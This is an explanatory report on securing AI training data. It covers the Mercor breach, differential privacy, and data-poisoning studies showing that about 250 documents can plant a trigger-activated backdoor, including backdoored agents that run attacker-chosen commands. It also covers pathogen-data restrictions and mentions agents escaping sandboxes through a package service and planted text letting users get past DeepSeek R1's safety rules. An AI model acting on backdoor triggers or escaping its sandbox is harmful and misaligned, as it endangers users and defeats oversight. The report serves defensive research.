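Mercor confirmed the breach in early April, saying it was one of thousands of companies affected by the altered software. The extortion gang Lapsus$ then claimed to have up to four terabytes of Mercor's data. Nolan (2026) reports in *Mercor, a $10 billion AI startup that works with companies including OpenAI* that the gang published samples that appeared to include Slack messages, internal support tickets and two videos of contractors talking to Mercor's AI systems. Mercor (2026) announced the results of its investigation on 25 June.

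| Subject | What Mercor has confirmed | What others claim |
|---|---|---|
| Amount of data | The intruder downloaded data; no figure | About 4 TB, according to Lapsus$ |
| Experts | A "very limited subset" of nearly five million had sensitive information affected | More than 40,000 people, according to a lawsuit |
| Source code | Nothing | 939 GB, according to the hackers and court filings |
| Customers | A "very limited" impact; details given to each customer privately | Datasets and training methods may have leaked, according to press reports |

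The figures for experts may not conflict, since 40,000 is less than 1% of five million. The four-terabyte total remains an unconfirmed claim. The Next Web presents it as Mercor's finding, but neither of Mercor's June statements gives a figure. The lawsuits don't independently confirm it either. *Mercor Data Breach*, a page by Hausfeld, a law firm suing the company, attributes its "several terabytes" to public reporting and allegations in court filings.

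The four-terabyte total is a poor measure of the loss that worried AI developers most. Roughly three of those terabytes are said to be interview videos and identity documents. A developer's instructions for choosing and labelling training data might fit in a few hundred kilobytes but would interest a competitor far more. The Next Web, relaying an investigation by Wired, reports that such instructions may have leaked. Mercor attributes the limited impact to many customers having the work done on their own platforms. That is plausible, but outsiders can't check it because Mercor shared its detailed findings only with the customers concerned.

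Meta paused its work with Mercor, while OpenAI investigated without pausing its own. Teiss' *AI recruitment startup Mercor says March data breach exposed client information* reports that Meta has since ended the relationship after a security review. Mercor said in June that "all frontier labs" had increased their work with it in the previous few months. The two accounts are hard to reconcile unless Mercor doesn't count Meta as a frontier lab.

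By 23 April, Mercor faced at least seven class actions, according to PYMNTS's *AI Startup Mercor Faces Lawsuit Over Data Breach* (2026), citing the Wall Street Journal. The plaintiffs say the breach exposed interview recordings, facial biometric data and screenshots of workers' computers. They also allege that Mercor monitored contractors' computers, shared the results with clients and trained AI models on recorded interviews. Mercor calls the claims speculative and says it complies with the law.

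### Where the copies are

Suppose a developer orders 5,000 worked diagnoses from a supplier, and 50 doctors write them. The data passes from the doctors to the supplier, then to the developer, then to the cluster of machines that trains the model. The table follows this hypothetical example and doesn't describe Mercor's own systems.

| Where the data is | Who can read it | Who controls that copy | Controls that fit |
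|---|---|---|---|
| The doctor's computer | The doctor, and any monitoring software | The doctor and the supplier | Work in a browser, with no saved files; access that ends with the project |
| The supplier's work platform | Assigned doctors, the supplier's staff, any program with a database password | The supplier | Narrow access rules, short-lived credentials, separate storage for each customer |
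| The supplier's messages, tickets and backups | Much of the supplier's staff, and outside software companies | The supplier | Classification and early deletion |
| The developer's data store | Data staff and researchers | The developer | Encryption, access by role, logs |
| The training cluster | Training programs and the engineers who run them | The developer | Read-only access from a separate environment |
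| The finished model | Anyone who can query it may see what it memorised | The developer, unless it publishes the weights | Leaving data out; differential privacy |

The developer has no direct control over the first three copies. The third is the easiest to overlook because people rarely think of support tickets as training data. But a ticket that reads "the model keeps missing drug interactions, so write more of those" reveals what the developer is working on and where its model is weak.

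Insiders can also be unauthorised readers. In September 2025, Scale AI, a rival supplier, sued Mercor and a former Scale employee. Bloomberg Government's *Scale AI Sues Rival Startup Mercor, Alleging Secrets Theft* (2025) reports Scale's allegation that the employee copied more than 100 documents, including customer strategies, to a personal Google Drive while in contact with Mercor. If that is true, the employee could take the documents without malware because their login gave access to them and the network allowed the upload.

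The developer can shorten the table by having the doctors work on its own platform. The supplier then finds and pays the doctors but doesn't need to hold the diagnoses. Mercor's account suggests that this arrangement protected many of its customers in March. It also moves a trust boundary, because 50 outsiders now log in to the developer's systems, and any of their computers could be compromised.

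### Which controls could have limited the breach

The main official guidance on this subject is *AI Data Security*, which the US National Security Agency issued in May 2025 with CISA, the FBI and agencies from Australia, New Zealand and Britain. It sets out ten practices, including classification, access control, encryption, secure deletion and regular risk assessments. Mercor hasn't published which stolen credentials the intruder used or how the company stored its data, so any judgement about what would have helped is partly guesswork.

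Companies could have avoided the altered package. Customers who ran LiteLLM's official Docker image (a ready-made bundle of the program and everything it needs) were unaffected, according to a LiteLLM notice quoted in *LiteLLM Suspected Supply Chain Incident*, a warning from the Turkish university METU. The image specified an exact, older version of each component instead of fetching the newest. Waiting a day before installing any new release would also have kept a company safe, because the altered versions were gone within hours, but it would delay genuine security fixes by a day.

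Customers would have been unwise to rely on LiteLLM to prevent a repeat. LiteLLM's *Security Update* (2026) announced a rebuilt release process on 30 March, with isolated environments and stronger checks. On 21 October, attackers got through that process too, and the altered version went out on PyPI and as a Docker image. Dholakia, Jaffer and colleagues (2026) report that the attackers had to defeat several independent controls. All earlier versions were safe, so customers who had locked their installation to one of them were again unaffected.

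Once malware has stolen a password, the damage depends on how long the password works and what it gives access to. A credential that expires after an hour is useless to a thief who tries it the next day. However, malware that is still running can steal the replacement, so short lifetimes work only if someone also removes the malware. Mercor now rotates all its credentials regularly, which suggests that it did so less consistently before.

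The access rules determine how much a stolen credential exposes. Under role-based access, every reviewer can open anything reviewers are allowed to see, so if the supplier has 200 projects, one reviewer's stolen password may expose all of them. Attribute-based access also checks facts about the person, the data and the request, such as whether the reviewer is assigned to the project, is using a company computer and is working before the project's end date. The same password then exposes only one project. Someone has to keep those facts up to date, though, which a supplier that hires and releases contractors every week will find tedious.

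Separate storage for each customer limits the damage in a similar way, provided that each store has its own credentials and keys.

Encryption would probably have helped less than its reputation suggests. The NSA recommends encrypting data in storage, in transit and during processing. This protects against someone who steals a disk or intercepts traffic, but a storage service decrypts files for any login with permission to read them, including a stolen one. The developer would be better protected if it held the key to its own data and could withdraw it. Withdrawing the key would immediately cut off a thief who had broken into the supplier, although the thief would keep any data already taken.

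If the hackers really took four terabytes over six days, they averaged about 62 megabits per second. A limit of 10 megabits per second would have held the total to about 650 GB and kept most of the videos from being taken. But the hackers could still have copied the 211 GB user database they claim to have in about two days. A supplier that handles video all day would also struggle to keep its limit that low.

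Deleting files early prevents their later theft, even if every other control fails. The NSA's section on deletion covers wiping drives before they are reused or discarded. For a supplier, the larger gain may come from keeping less data. A year after interviewing a doctor, for example, a company might still need a record that it checked her identity, but not the video of the interview. The NSA also recommends masking, which replaces sensitive details with realistic false ones, so that fewer of the remaining copies contain sensitive data.

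Classification and logs matter most after a breach. Mercor took almost three months to work out whose information the intruder had downloaded. A company that has already labelled its files and recorded who read them can find this out by searching its records, as long as the intruder couldn't alter those records.

A developer can't configure its supplier's systems, so it has to get most of these controls through a contract. The contract can specify where copies may exist, who may read them, when the supplier must delete them, how soon it must report a breach, and whether the developer may inspect the logs. None of the NSA's ten practices covers such terms, the lifetime of credentials, or the separation of one customer's data from another's. The NSA's advice on data suppliers is mostly about whether their data is accurate and free of tampering. Inaccurate or altered data is a real danger too,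 but this advice would not have prompted a customer to ask Mercor who could read its project files.

### When the model reveals its training data

The NSA advises that an AI system's output should generally have the same classification as the data that went in. Applied strictly, this rule would make every answer from a model trained on confidential diagnoses confidential, so the developer could not offer the model to the public. There is a good reason for the rule, even though it sounds excessive.

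A language model learns by predicting the next token in its training text. Sometimes the easiest way to predict a passage is to memorise it, particularly if the passage is unusual or appears many times. Someone who gives the model the opening words may then get the rest. In 2021, a team led by Nicholas Carlini generated large amounts of text from GPT-2, OpenAI's 2019 model, and picked out 1,800 samples that looked memorised. They confirmed that 604 were in the training data, some of which contained people's names, telephone numbers and addresses. The extraction method that OpenAI patched, and that later worked on Google's models, also exploited memorisation.

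Memorisation also makes deletion less effective. If the supplier and the developer both erase the 5,000 diagnoses after training, the model may still reproduce some of them. A filter can block exact copies, but it will probably miss a close paraphrase or a translation.

### Differential privacy and its price

The version of differential privacy given for the hospital's letters used one parameter, ε. Large models normally need a looser version, which adds a second parameter, δ, to the same inequality:

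P[M(D) ∈ S] ≤ e^ε × P[M(D′) ∈ S] + δ.

As before, D and D′ are datasets that differ in one record, and ε limits how much more likely that record can make any result. With ε = 2, and ignoring δ, the limit is a factor of e², or about 7.4. An attacker who thinks there is a 1% chance that a particular diagnosis was in the training data can raise that estimate to about 7% at most by studying the model. If the attacker starts at 50%, the estimate can rise to 88%, so ε = 2 is a meaningful limit but not a very strict one.

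The δ term allows for results that break the first limit. It has to be much smaller than one divided by the number of records. A procedure that published one record at random out of a million would satisfy the inequality with δ equal to one in a million, yet it would expose one person completely.

To meet the inequality, the training program calculates how each record would change the model's weights and shrinks any change that is too large. It then sums the changes and adds random noise before updating the weights. The noise hides the contribution of any one record, but patterns that many records share remain. Larger batches of records make the noise less damaging but need more computing power.

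Google released VaultGemma, a model trained in this way, in September 2025. *VaultGemma* (2025) describes a model with a billion parameters and the same mixture of training data as Google's Gemma 2 models. Google set ε at no more than 2 and δ at no more than 1.1 × 10⁻¹⁰, and counted each sequence of 1,024 tokens as one record. A sequence is about 750 words, so a 3,000-word medical report would fill roughly four. For the whole report, ε rises to 8 and the factor to almost 3,000, which gives very little protection.

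The privacy made VaultGemma less useful than ordinary models, as its team acknowledges. *The Privacy-Hallucination Tradeoff in Differentially Private Language Models* (2026) measured the difference with FactScore, the share of factual claims in a text that a reference source supports. On science topics, VaultGemma averaged 39.5%, compared with 50.4% for Gemma 3 1B, an ordinary Google model of similar size, and 39.1% for the seven-year-old GPT-2. On AI topics, VaultGemma scored 43.2%, well above GPT-2's 27.7% but almost nine points below Gemma 3 1B.

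Only part of that gap is due to privacy, since Gemma 3 is a newer design than the Gemma 2 models whose data VaultGemma shares. The paper's averages look more reliable than its counts of mostly accurate answers. On science topics, for example, the paper reports that a quarter of VaultGemma's answers scored 60% or more, but it counts only about a tenth as reaching 50%.

Differential privacy would not have helped Mercor, because the intruder took stored files rather than extracting data from a model. It also does not protect a developer's methods. If all 5,000 diagnoses follow the same secret reasoning style, the model will learn that style despite the noise, and anyone who uses the model can study it.

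A less demanding option is to train the base model normally and apply differential privacy only during fine-tuning. The VaultGemma paper warns that this can create a false sense of security, because the base model's training data remains exposed. It might still be reasonable for protecting the diagnoses, since they enter the model only during fine-tuning. But protecting the doctors as well would mean counting everything one doctor wrote as a single record. The dataset would then have only 50 records, and the noise needed to hide any one of them would probably prevent the model from learning most of what the developer paid for.

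## The 250-document poisoning experiment and who can change training data

Data poisoning means inserting or altering training data so that the resulting model misbehaves, whereas Mercor's intruders copied data. Poisoning doesn't always require a break-in, because developers train language models largely on text from the public web, where anyone can publish.

Much of the research concerns backdoors, hidden behaviours that appear only when the input contains a particular trigger, such as an odd phrase. Ordinary tests will probably miss them, because the model behaves normally without the trigger. *Poisoning Attacks on LLMs Require a Near-constant Number of Poison Samples* (Souly, Rando and colleagues, 2025) measured how much poisoned text it takes to create a backdoor. The team came mainly from Anthropic, the UK government's AI Security Institute and the Alan Turing Institute, Britain's national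 institute for data science and AI.

### Seventy-two models and a harmless test

The team trained models of four sizes from scratch, with 600 million, 2 billion, 7 billion and 13 billion parameters (another name for weights). The standard amount of training text was about 20 tokens per parameter, or 260 billion tokens for the largest model. The team scattered 100, 250 or 500 poisoned documents through each model's training text. They also trained the two smaller sizes on half and double the standard amount of text, and repeated every combination three times, for 72 models in total.

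The planted behaviour was harmless, as the model was meant to produce gibberish when the trigger appeared. The team measured this by perplexity, which is high when text is hard to predict. An increase of 50 means visibly damaged text, and the increase exceeded 200 at every model size with 250 poisoned documents. The attack failed with 100 documents. Halving or doubling the amount of clean text made little difference.

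The 250 documents contained about 420,000 tokens. As a share of the largest model's training data, that is

420,000 ÷ 260,000,000,000 ≈ 0.0000016, or 0.00016%.

The 250 poisoned documents made up 0.0035% of the smallest model's training data, about 22 times their share of the largest model's, yet both models learned the backdoor.

Smaller experiments gave similar results. In one, the backdoor made a model switch from English to German. In another, the team fine-tuned an existing model to answer harmful questions only when the trigger was present. Increasing the clean data from 1,000 to 100,000 examples barely changed how well a given number of poisoned examples worked.

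### From a percentage to a number

Earlier research assumed that an attacker had to control a fixed percentage of the training data, for example 0.1%. For the 13-billion-parameter model, 0.1% is 260 million tokens, or about 155,000 documents of the length used in this study. A model ten times larger, trained on ten times as much text, would require 1.55 million documents. On that assumption, a designer could reasonably have lowered the likelihood rating for poisoning with each new generation of models.

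If the number of poisoned documents an attack needs stays near 250, a larger training set no longer protects the model. It gives the attacker more places to put those documents and the defender more text to check. If the clean documents are as long as the poisoned ones, about one document in 620,000 in the largest model's training data is poisoned. Someone who reads 10,000 of those documents at random has a 1.6% chance of seeing at least one poisoned document.

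Filters also have to be extremely accurate. If a filter catches a share r of the poisoned documents, the attacker has to submit 250 ÷ (1 − r) of them, which is 25,000 for a filter that catches 99%. In *AI Integrity*, a report for the think tank Institute for AI Policy and Strategy, Banerjee and Aarne (2026) calculate that if a model is trained on 100 trillion tokens and its filter catches 99.9% of poisoned documents, poison needs to make up only 0.00029% of the text. (They assume shorter documents than the experiment used. With the longer ones, the figure is 0.00042%.) Both calculations assume that the filter misses documents at random. This favours the defender, because an attacker who finds one document that gets through can probably write others like it.

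Anthropic argues that the result helps attackers less than it might seem to, because their main difficulty was always getting any material into a training set. It also says it is unclear whether the pattern holds for larger models or more harmful behaviours. The imagined model in *AI Integrity* has 5 trillion parameters, nearly 400 times as many as the largest tested. Souly and colleagues did not test whether the backdoors survive the later training that turns a raw model into an assistant.

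The fixed number of documents applies to backdoors, not to general damage. In *A Solvable Theory of Pre-training Data Poisoning*, Halder, Dey and Pehlevan (2026) found that a model's overall loss of quality grows roughly as Cεᵃ, where ε is the poisoned share of the data and C and a depend on the model and its training. An attacker who wants to make a model worse overall therefore still needs to poison a meaningful percentage of the data.

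### What later tests found

No published study appears to have repeated the experiment on much larger models. The closest follow-up, *Agentic Backdoors via Pretraining Poisoning* (Hu, Hu and colleagues, 2026), tested a more dangerous behaviour but in smaller models. It shares two authors with the 2025 study, so it isn't an independent check.

Researchers trained models with 0.6 to 4 billion parameters on 100 billion tokens each, then used only clean data to turn them into agents that run commands on a computer. Poisoned text in the original training data planted a backdoor that made the agent run a command chosen by the attacker. A test prompt counted as a success if any of 32 attempts worked. With 0.1% of the original text poisoned, the attack succeeded against the largest agent on 92.7% of prompts when the trigger was ordinary text in the user's own request, and on 10.5% when the trigger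 was a rare string in other material. If all prompts were equally vulnerable, a success rate of about 8% per attempt would be enough to produce the 92.7% figure.

A backdoor can therefore survive clean later training. But the study gives little support to the idea that 250 documents are enough for any behaviour. In a single run with 2,500 poisoned documents, which held slightly more text in total than the 250 in the earlier study, the rare trigger worked on only 1.4% of prompts. The harder behaviour seems to need more poisoned data. All the models were also trained on the same amount of text, so the study could not test whether the required number of poisoned documents stays constant as the training data grows.

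*Pretraining Data Can Be Poisoned through Computational Propaganda* (Graf, Hajishirzi and colleagues, 2026) examines how easily outsiders can get text into a training set through public comments on websites. About 3.4% of the sampled pages had comments, 72% of comments survived conversion to plain text, and 5.5% of those passed the quality filters. Multiplying these rates gives a chance of about 0.13% per page, so an attacker would have to try roughly 190,000 pages to get 250 poisoned documents into the training set. Graf and colleagues consider that feasible with automation. They simulated the comments instead of posting them on real sites, and they used one public set of filters, so a company's own filters might do better or worse.

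They also planted a preference for one company over its rival in models of up to 1.3 billion parameters, but clean fine-tuning removed most of the effect. With 0.1% poison, the smallest model kept 7.4 points of an 18.6-point shift, and the largest kept 2.6 points of a 19-point shift. In the agent study, larger models were more vulnerable. A plausible reason is that a model can unlearn a general preference from many clean conversations, but those conversations almost never contain a backdoor's trigger.

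### Controlling changes to the data

Suppose the developer in the Mercor section receives its 5,000 diagnoses and wants to make sure that nobody alters them before training.

1. It creates a provenance record of who wrote each diagnosis, when it arrived and whether a model helped to write it. Later edits, such as removing names, go into the same record.
2. It puts the batch in quarantine, away from approved data, while filters and people check it. The staging area in the SL5 draft has this purpose.
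3. It calculates a cryptographic hash of each approved file. This is a short fingerprint, typically 256 bits long, that changes unpredictably if even one letter of the file changes. With a good hash function, nobody knows a practical way to make a second file with the same fingerprint.
4. Someone other than the person who submitted the batch approves it and signs the list of hashes with a private key. Anyone with the matching public key can check the signature. Without it, an intruder who altered a diagnosis could simply replace the hash as well.
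5. It saves the approved files as a fixed snapshot, on storage that allows each file to be written only once. The training program can read the snapshot but not change it, and it checks the signature and hashes before it starts.
6. If someone later finds poison, the developer goes back to a clean snapshot and retrains the model.

The snapshot also prevents changes between the check and the training run. Some public datasets are lists of web addresses instead of files, so an attacker can change a page after someone checks it but before the developer downloads it. Graf and colleagues cite researchers who showed that an attacker could do this by buying web addresses that a dataset still listed.

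The filters need similar protection, because an insider who can't change the data may be able to weaken the program that screens it. Banerjee and Aarne recommend that several people approve any change to a filter, and that developers regularly plant known bad examples to check that the filter still catches them. They also warn that senior executives can often override security controls. *A Research Agenda for Secret Loyalties*, which concerns models that covertly serve a particular person or government, calls for strict controls on access to the training process that also apply to executives.

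A developer that saved copies of the model during training may be able to restart from one made before the poisoned batch instead of retraining from the beginning, but only if it recorded which data the model was trained on and when. Banerjee and Aarne expect that a full record of every training step would take too much storage. Training the poisoned model further on clean data takes less computation but is less certain to remove the backdoor. In the 2025 study, this weakened the German-language backdoor only gradually, and by different amounts depending on how the poisoned data had been mixed in.

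### When the data was hostile from the start

Most of these controls protect data after the developer has received it. They offer much less protection if one of the 50 doctors wrote misleading diagnoses, or if a web page was already malicious when the developer copied it.

| Control | If someone alters good data later | If the data was hostile at its source |
|---|---|---|
| Provenance record | Shows who made each recorded change | Helps remove the data once somebody identifies the bad source |
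| Hash | Reveals the change | Fails, because the file matches its fingerprint |
| Signature | Shows that the approved list is intact | Fails, because the approver signed the poison |
| Fixed snapshot | Blocks the change | Preserves the poison, though investigators can examine it |
| Separate approval | Stops an insider acting alone | Works only if the approver recognises the problem |
| Quarantine | Gives no protection once the data leaves it | Works only if a check or a warning exposes the data in time |
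| Retraining from a clean copy | Works if an earlier snapshot is intact | Fails until the developer can tell which data to leave out |

Better inspection of the data would help with several rows in the last column, but inspection isn't reliable. *Phantom Transfer* (2026) tested six defences that examine the data and found that poisoning can survive them. According to Banerjee and Aarne, poisoning survived even when a model acting as judge had the exact details of how the attack worked.

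Developers can also be more selective about sources. Graf and colleagues suggest giving less weight to pages where anyone can post without logging in, handling comments separately from the main text, and comparing copies of a page saved at different times to find additions. These measures would discard some useful writing, and none would catch a page whose owner wrote the hostile content.

Hu and colleagues therefore recommend limiting what the finished agent can do, with a sandbox, least privilege and human confirmation for risky commands. Their poisoned models scored about as well as clean ones on ordinary tests, so a good score is no reason to relax these limits. CaMeL's separation of planner and reader would not be enough if the trigger were in the user's own request, because the planner reads that request and may write the harmful step into the plan. A policy would then have to block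 the tool call.

### Why protecting integrity differs from preventing theft

Anyone who can read a model's weights may be able to steal them, but poisoning a model requires write access to something it learns from, which may be a public website. Limits on outgoing data slow the theft of a terabyte of weights, but they do nothing to stop an attacker from adding 420,000 tokens to the training data, which would be about 2 MB of ordinary text.

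Protecting training data from tampering can conflict with protecting it from theft. Banerjee and Aarne recommend keeping copies in several places, so that damage to one copy is easy to detect and repair, but each extra copy gives a thief another target. A theft leaves the developer's own model unchanged, whereas a poisoned model may harm its users and pass the fault on to later models if it is used to generate their training data. Protection from tampering also matters for open-weight models, whose weights are already public.

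Banerjee and Aarne propose that NIST write voluntary standards that cover both theft and integrity. The standards would have three tiers, which assume the same attackers as RAND's SL3, SL4 and SL5. NIST would start with the SL3 tier and add the higher tiers as the technology matures.

During development, the standards would cover provenance, insider threats, and a requirement that several people approve access. After release, they would cover regular checks that the weights in use match a signed hash. Checking weights during training is much harder because they change constantly, so there is no fixed hash to compare them with. The proposal doesn't assign controls to tiers, so a developer could not yet use it to decide which controls to build.

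RAND's attacker classes also suit theft better than poisoning. The SL3 tier is meant to stop criminal gangs, but Banerjee and Aarne themselves think criminals have little financial reason to attack a model's integrity. Some poisoning also needs few resources. Banerjee and Aarne report that in 2025 a lone security researcher known as Pliny the Liberator put text in public code repositories, and that this text ended up in the training data of DeepSeek R1, a Chinese model, and let users get past its safety rules. He did not need to break into DeepSeek, so stricter access controls inside the company would not have stopped him.

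## Biosecurity Data Levels and restricted access to pathogen data

Checks for poisoning don't help when accurate data is itself dangerous, as some data from virus research is. Two papers from February 2026, both co-written by Jassi Pannu, a health security researcher at Johns Hopkins University, propose restricting such data before AI developers can collect it. *Biological data governance in an age of AI* (Bloomfield, Black and colleagues, 2026) argues for the restrictions in the journal *Science*, and *Securing Dual-Use Pathogen Data of Concern* (Bloomfield, Berke and colleagues, 2026) works out the details. The proposed scheme sorts biological data into five Biosecurity Data Levels, BDL-0 to BDL-4, according to the abilities the data could give a model. The levels would apply before anyone trains a model, unlike capability thresholds, which take effect once a developer has a model to test.

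The two papers have 15 authors between them. A separate group of more than 100 researchers endorsed a general call for data controls after the 50th anniversary of the Asilomar conference, a 1975 meeting on the safety of genetic engineering. Press reports confused the two groups. Axios' *AI's big biosecurity blind spot* says the larger group endorsed the framework itself, and Newsmax's *Scientists* (2026) says it published the paper. The papers' abstracts say only that the group endorsed the general call. This endorsement is good evidence that many scientists accept some limits on data, but it doesn't show that they agree on five levels or on which data belong in each.

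### The five levels

Most biological data would stay at BDL-0, with no restrictions. The two highest levels rely on trusted research environments, which are secured facilities where approved users analyse data without taking it away. Results can leave only after they have been checked. The table describes the levels in general terms. From BDL-1 upwards, each level adds its controls to those of the level below.

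| Level | What a model could learn from the data | Who gets access | Main controls |
|---|---|---|---|
| BDL-0 | Anything not covered by the other levels | Everyone | None required; monitoring is optional |
| BDL-1 | General patterns in viruses that infect animals, plants and other complex organisms | Users under managed access | Access logs, limits on downloads, alerts for unusual activity |
| BDL-2 | How viruses that could cause pandemics in animals behave | Users with an accredited identity | Hardware keys, watermarks, alerts shared between institutions |
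| BDL-3 | How viruses that infect people spread and cause disease | Users with approval for a particular purpose | A trusted research environment, decoy records |
| BDL-4 | What could make a potential pandemic virus more dangerous than its natural form | Users who pass screening beforehand | A trusted research environment with stricter identity checks and provenance records |

The names of the Biosecurity Data Levels (BDLs) resemble those of laboratory biosafety levels, but the two scales are unrelated. An experiment in a biosafety level 2 laboratory could produce data at any BDL.

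Bloomfield and colleagues define each level by what the data is "reasonably anticipated" to teach a model, but they also criticise American research rules for asking scientists what they "reasonably anticipate", because the phrase leaves too much to individual judgement. Their solution is for an expert board to turn the categories into objective rules about virus families, types of data and quantities. Until those rules exist, two laboratories could put the same dataset at different levels.

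Some of the technical controls are also immature. A watermark is a hidden mark that shows whose copy of a dataset leaked, but it may not survive edits to the data. Decoys are fake records that no legitimate project should need, so opening one triggers an alarm. However, a decoy that slipped into a legitimate training set would poison it. Bloomfield and colleagues recognise this risk and suggest making decoys realistic but biologically impossible. That might stop a thief from using them, but a model trained on them would still learn false information.

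### A request for high-level data

Suppose a virologist at the hospital wants to train a model on BDL-4 data to help choose between vaccine candidates. Under the proposal, her request would go roughly as follows.

1. **Identity.** She proves who she is with a hardware key and a second login step. Her institution signs an agreement that limits the data to projects in the public interest. She may also have to take a course in biosecurity.
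2. **Project approval.** Reviewers decide whether her project is legitimate, with help from an automated risk score. By default, the environment holds only the variables that the project needs, and it provides summaries instead of raw genetic sequences where summaries are enough.
3. **Isolated computing.** She sends her code to the data. The code runs in a virtual machine or container that accepts no connections from the internet, and the environment controls which software packages she can install.
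4. **Checked output.** Before any result leaves, a person checks it for private information and for dangerous biological content. Statistics and averages are the easiest to release.
5. **Weights.** Her finished model stays inside, because its weights may contain memorised data and would give anyone who copied them the abilities that the controls are meant to restrict.

The ban on taking weights away seems to cover only models trained on the most hazardous data. Bloomfield and colleagues also mention safety tests that a model must pass before it leaves, and limits on how its developer may then release it.

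These steps mostly assume that the possible attacker is a person. If the virologist has an AI agent write and run her code, the environment has to confine the agent too. OpenAI's sandboxes also controlled package installation, but its agents escaped through the package service.

### OpenSAFELY and the difficulty of large training runs

The closest existing model is OpenSAFELY, a platform for analysing electronic health records in England. Researchers run their code on the platform, where the records carry pseudonyms instead of names, and they can take away only results that have been checked. Bloomfield and colleagues cite it, along with similar facilities in Britain and the United States, as evidence that many researchers can do useful work without holding the data. They acknowledge that none of these examples involves large-scale AI training.

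Large training runs are harder partly because their output is difficult to check. A study of health records might produce a table of 200 numbers, which a person can check in a few minutes. Reading every number in a model with 3 billion parameters, at one per second, would take 95 years and would not show what the model could do. The facility therefore has to either keep the weights or test the model's behaviour, and tests can miss things.

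Training also needs many specialised chips close to the data, which a facility built for statistics doesn't have. Bloomfield and colleagues expect that large training runs may require special clusters or partnerships with big cloud companies. Such a partnership creates a new trust boundary, since the cloud company's staff run the machines that hold the data. Confidential computing, which uses hardware to hide data from a machine's administrators, could help. But few academic researchers have access to this hardware, and Bloomfield and colleagues warn that keeping data hidden throughout a research project "may be very difficult or impossible".

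All of Us, a US National Institutes of Health (NIH) research programme that holds health and genetic data from American volunteers, already applies a strict version of the rule on weights. Researchers can build a model inside its online workbench but can't take the model out. The National Academies' *The Age of AI in the Life Sciences* (2025) concludes that All of Us may therefore be a poor template for data used to train biological AI, though the programme shows that a facility can keep the whole process, from data to finished tool, inside a sandbox.

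### Does withholding data limit what a model can do?

The data levels are justified only if training a model without certain data leaves it without certain abilities. The early evidence comes from developers who left data out of their own models. The developers of ESM3, a model that generates proteins, removed a large set of viral proteins from the training data of the version they released openly. Maiwald, McNeill and colleagues (2026) report in *The Effectiveness and Durability of Pretraining Data Filtering in Protein Language Models* that the removal made the model substantially worse at predicting how mutations affect viral proteins and had little effect on its predictions for other proteins.

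The training data for Evo 2, a DNA model, excluded the genomes of viruses that infect eukaryotes (organisms whose cells have a nucleus, including people). The model did badly on tasks involving human viruses. This is weaker evidence than the ESM3 result because there is no unfiltered version of Evo 2 to compare it with. Pannu and Tina Hernandez-Boussard helped write both the data-level proposal and the Evo 2 paper.

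O'Brien, Casper and colleagues (2025) ran the main experiment on language models, in *Deep Ignorance*. They removed text about dual-use biology (biology with both beneficial and harmful uses) from the training data in several stages, and tested the effect on models with up to 6.9 billion parameters. The filtered models scored low on questions used as a proxy for knowledge of biological threats, and their general abilities were unaffected. The filtering also withstood up to 10,000 steps of hostile fine-tuning on about 300 million tokens, far more than it usually takes to undo a safeguard added after training. However, a filtered model may still use information in a prompt, so filtering may give less protection in a chatbot that can search the scientific literature.

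In October 2026, the UK's AI Security Institute published a more controlled comparison for biology by Maiwald and colleagues. They trained protein models of five sizes, from 8 million to 3 billion parameters, with about 315 billion tokens for each model. At each size, they compared a model trained on all the data with models trained on filtered data. The broadest filter removed every viral protein and its close relatives, while the narrowest removed only proteins from viruses that infect people.

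One test measured the correlation between each model's ranking of mutations and laboratory results, where 1 is a perfect match. For the largest model, removing all viral proteins from the training data lowered the average correlation by 0.124 across 31 sets of results on viral proteins, but hardly changed the average across 186 sets on other proteins. From the smallest model to the largest, the average on viral proteins rose by 0.196 without filtering and by only 0.071 with it. On other proteins, it rose by about 0.23 in both cases.

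The narrow filter was also surprisingly effective. In the 650-million-parameter model, removing 0.11% of the data worsened the prediction of viral sequences 63% as much as removing 4.8% did. This supports the idea that governments could restrict a small category of data and leave the rest open.

But most of the average drop of 0.124 came from one family of viruses, the only one for which the researchers could be confident that the largest model had got worse at all on this test. They trained each model once, so some differences between sizes may be due to chance. The tests also measure how well a model predicts facts about viruses, not whether it could help anyone cause harm. Two of the researchers, Aaron Maiwald and Oliver Crook, also co-wrote the data-level proposal.

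### What later fine-tuning restored

Maiwald and colleagues restored almost all the lost performance by fine-tuning the filtered models on the data they had removed. This took a modest amount of computing at every model size, though larger models needed more. Earlier work on Evo 2 had shown that fine-tuning on excluded data improved some of the relevant abilities. *Best Practices for Biorisk Evaluations on Open-Weight Bio-Foundation Models* (Wei, Che and colleagues, 2025) also found that fine-tuning quickly restored excluded knowledge in some cases, and that filtered models may already contain some relevant information.

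Filtering alone is therefore a weak safeguard for a model whose weights anyone can download. AISI's *Pretraining data filtering in open-weight biological models* (2026) notes that developers have sometimes used filtering to justify releasing weights openly. These results make that justification much less convincing.

The same results strengthen the case for restricting the data, because this kind of fine-tuning needs the missing data. A developer can leave a dataset out of a model's training, but if the dataset is on a public website, somebody else can fine-tune the model on it. Pannu told Axios that legitimate researchers should have access, but that nobody should post such data where "no one can track who downloads it". Bloomfield and colleagues go further and suggest that good data controls would make it safer to release models openly.

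### Data that is useful, public or easy to infer

The National Academies doubt that anyone can identify the dangerous data, because it is hard to trace a neural network's prediction back to particular training data. They think it infeasible to find data points whose removal would prevent a harmful prediction, such as how a virus could become more virulent, without also preventing a useful one, such as whether a virus used to deliver a vaccine is harmless. Developers would have to exclude large amounts of data, which would hinder research.

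The data levels avoid part of this problem because they restrict access to the data instead of removing it from science, so approved researchers could still use all of it. The success of the narrow filter also suggests that a restricted category doesn't have to be large. But the hospital's virologist needs much the same data as an attacker would. If nobody can separate the useful data from the dangerous data, the scheme's security depends mainly on how well it checks users.

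A second difficulty is that a great deal of data about viruses is already public. Governments can't recall it, so Bloomfield and colleagues would apply the rules only to newly created data. This is realistic, but the scheme could not have prevented Maiwald and colleagues' fine-tuning, which used only public data. BDL-1, which covers ordinary genetic sequences, would probably do little about viruses that scientists have already sequenced.

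The higher levels concern functional data, which links a virus's genes to what the virus does. Laboratories have to run experiments to produce it. Pannu, Bloomfield and colleagues (2025), in *Dual-use capabilities of concern of biological AI models*, describe functional data as a current barrier to more capable models, so restricting new functional data could matter a lot. They also observe that automated laboratories, which researchers can hire remotely, can do a growing share of the work of producing data, so the barrier may not last.

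The levels would also lose much of their value if a model could infer the restricted facts from unrestricted data. Bloomfield and colleagues assume that a model needs closely related data to gain an ability, and they call their categories hypotheses that need testing. They acknowledge that some models already predict from sequences alone how well viruses function, and say they would have to revise the levels if models generalise widely.

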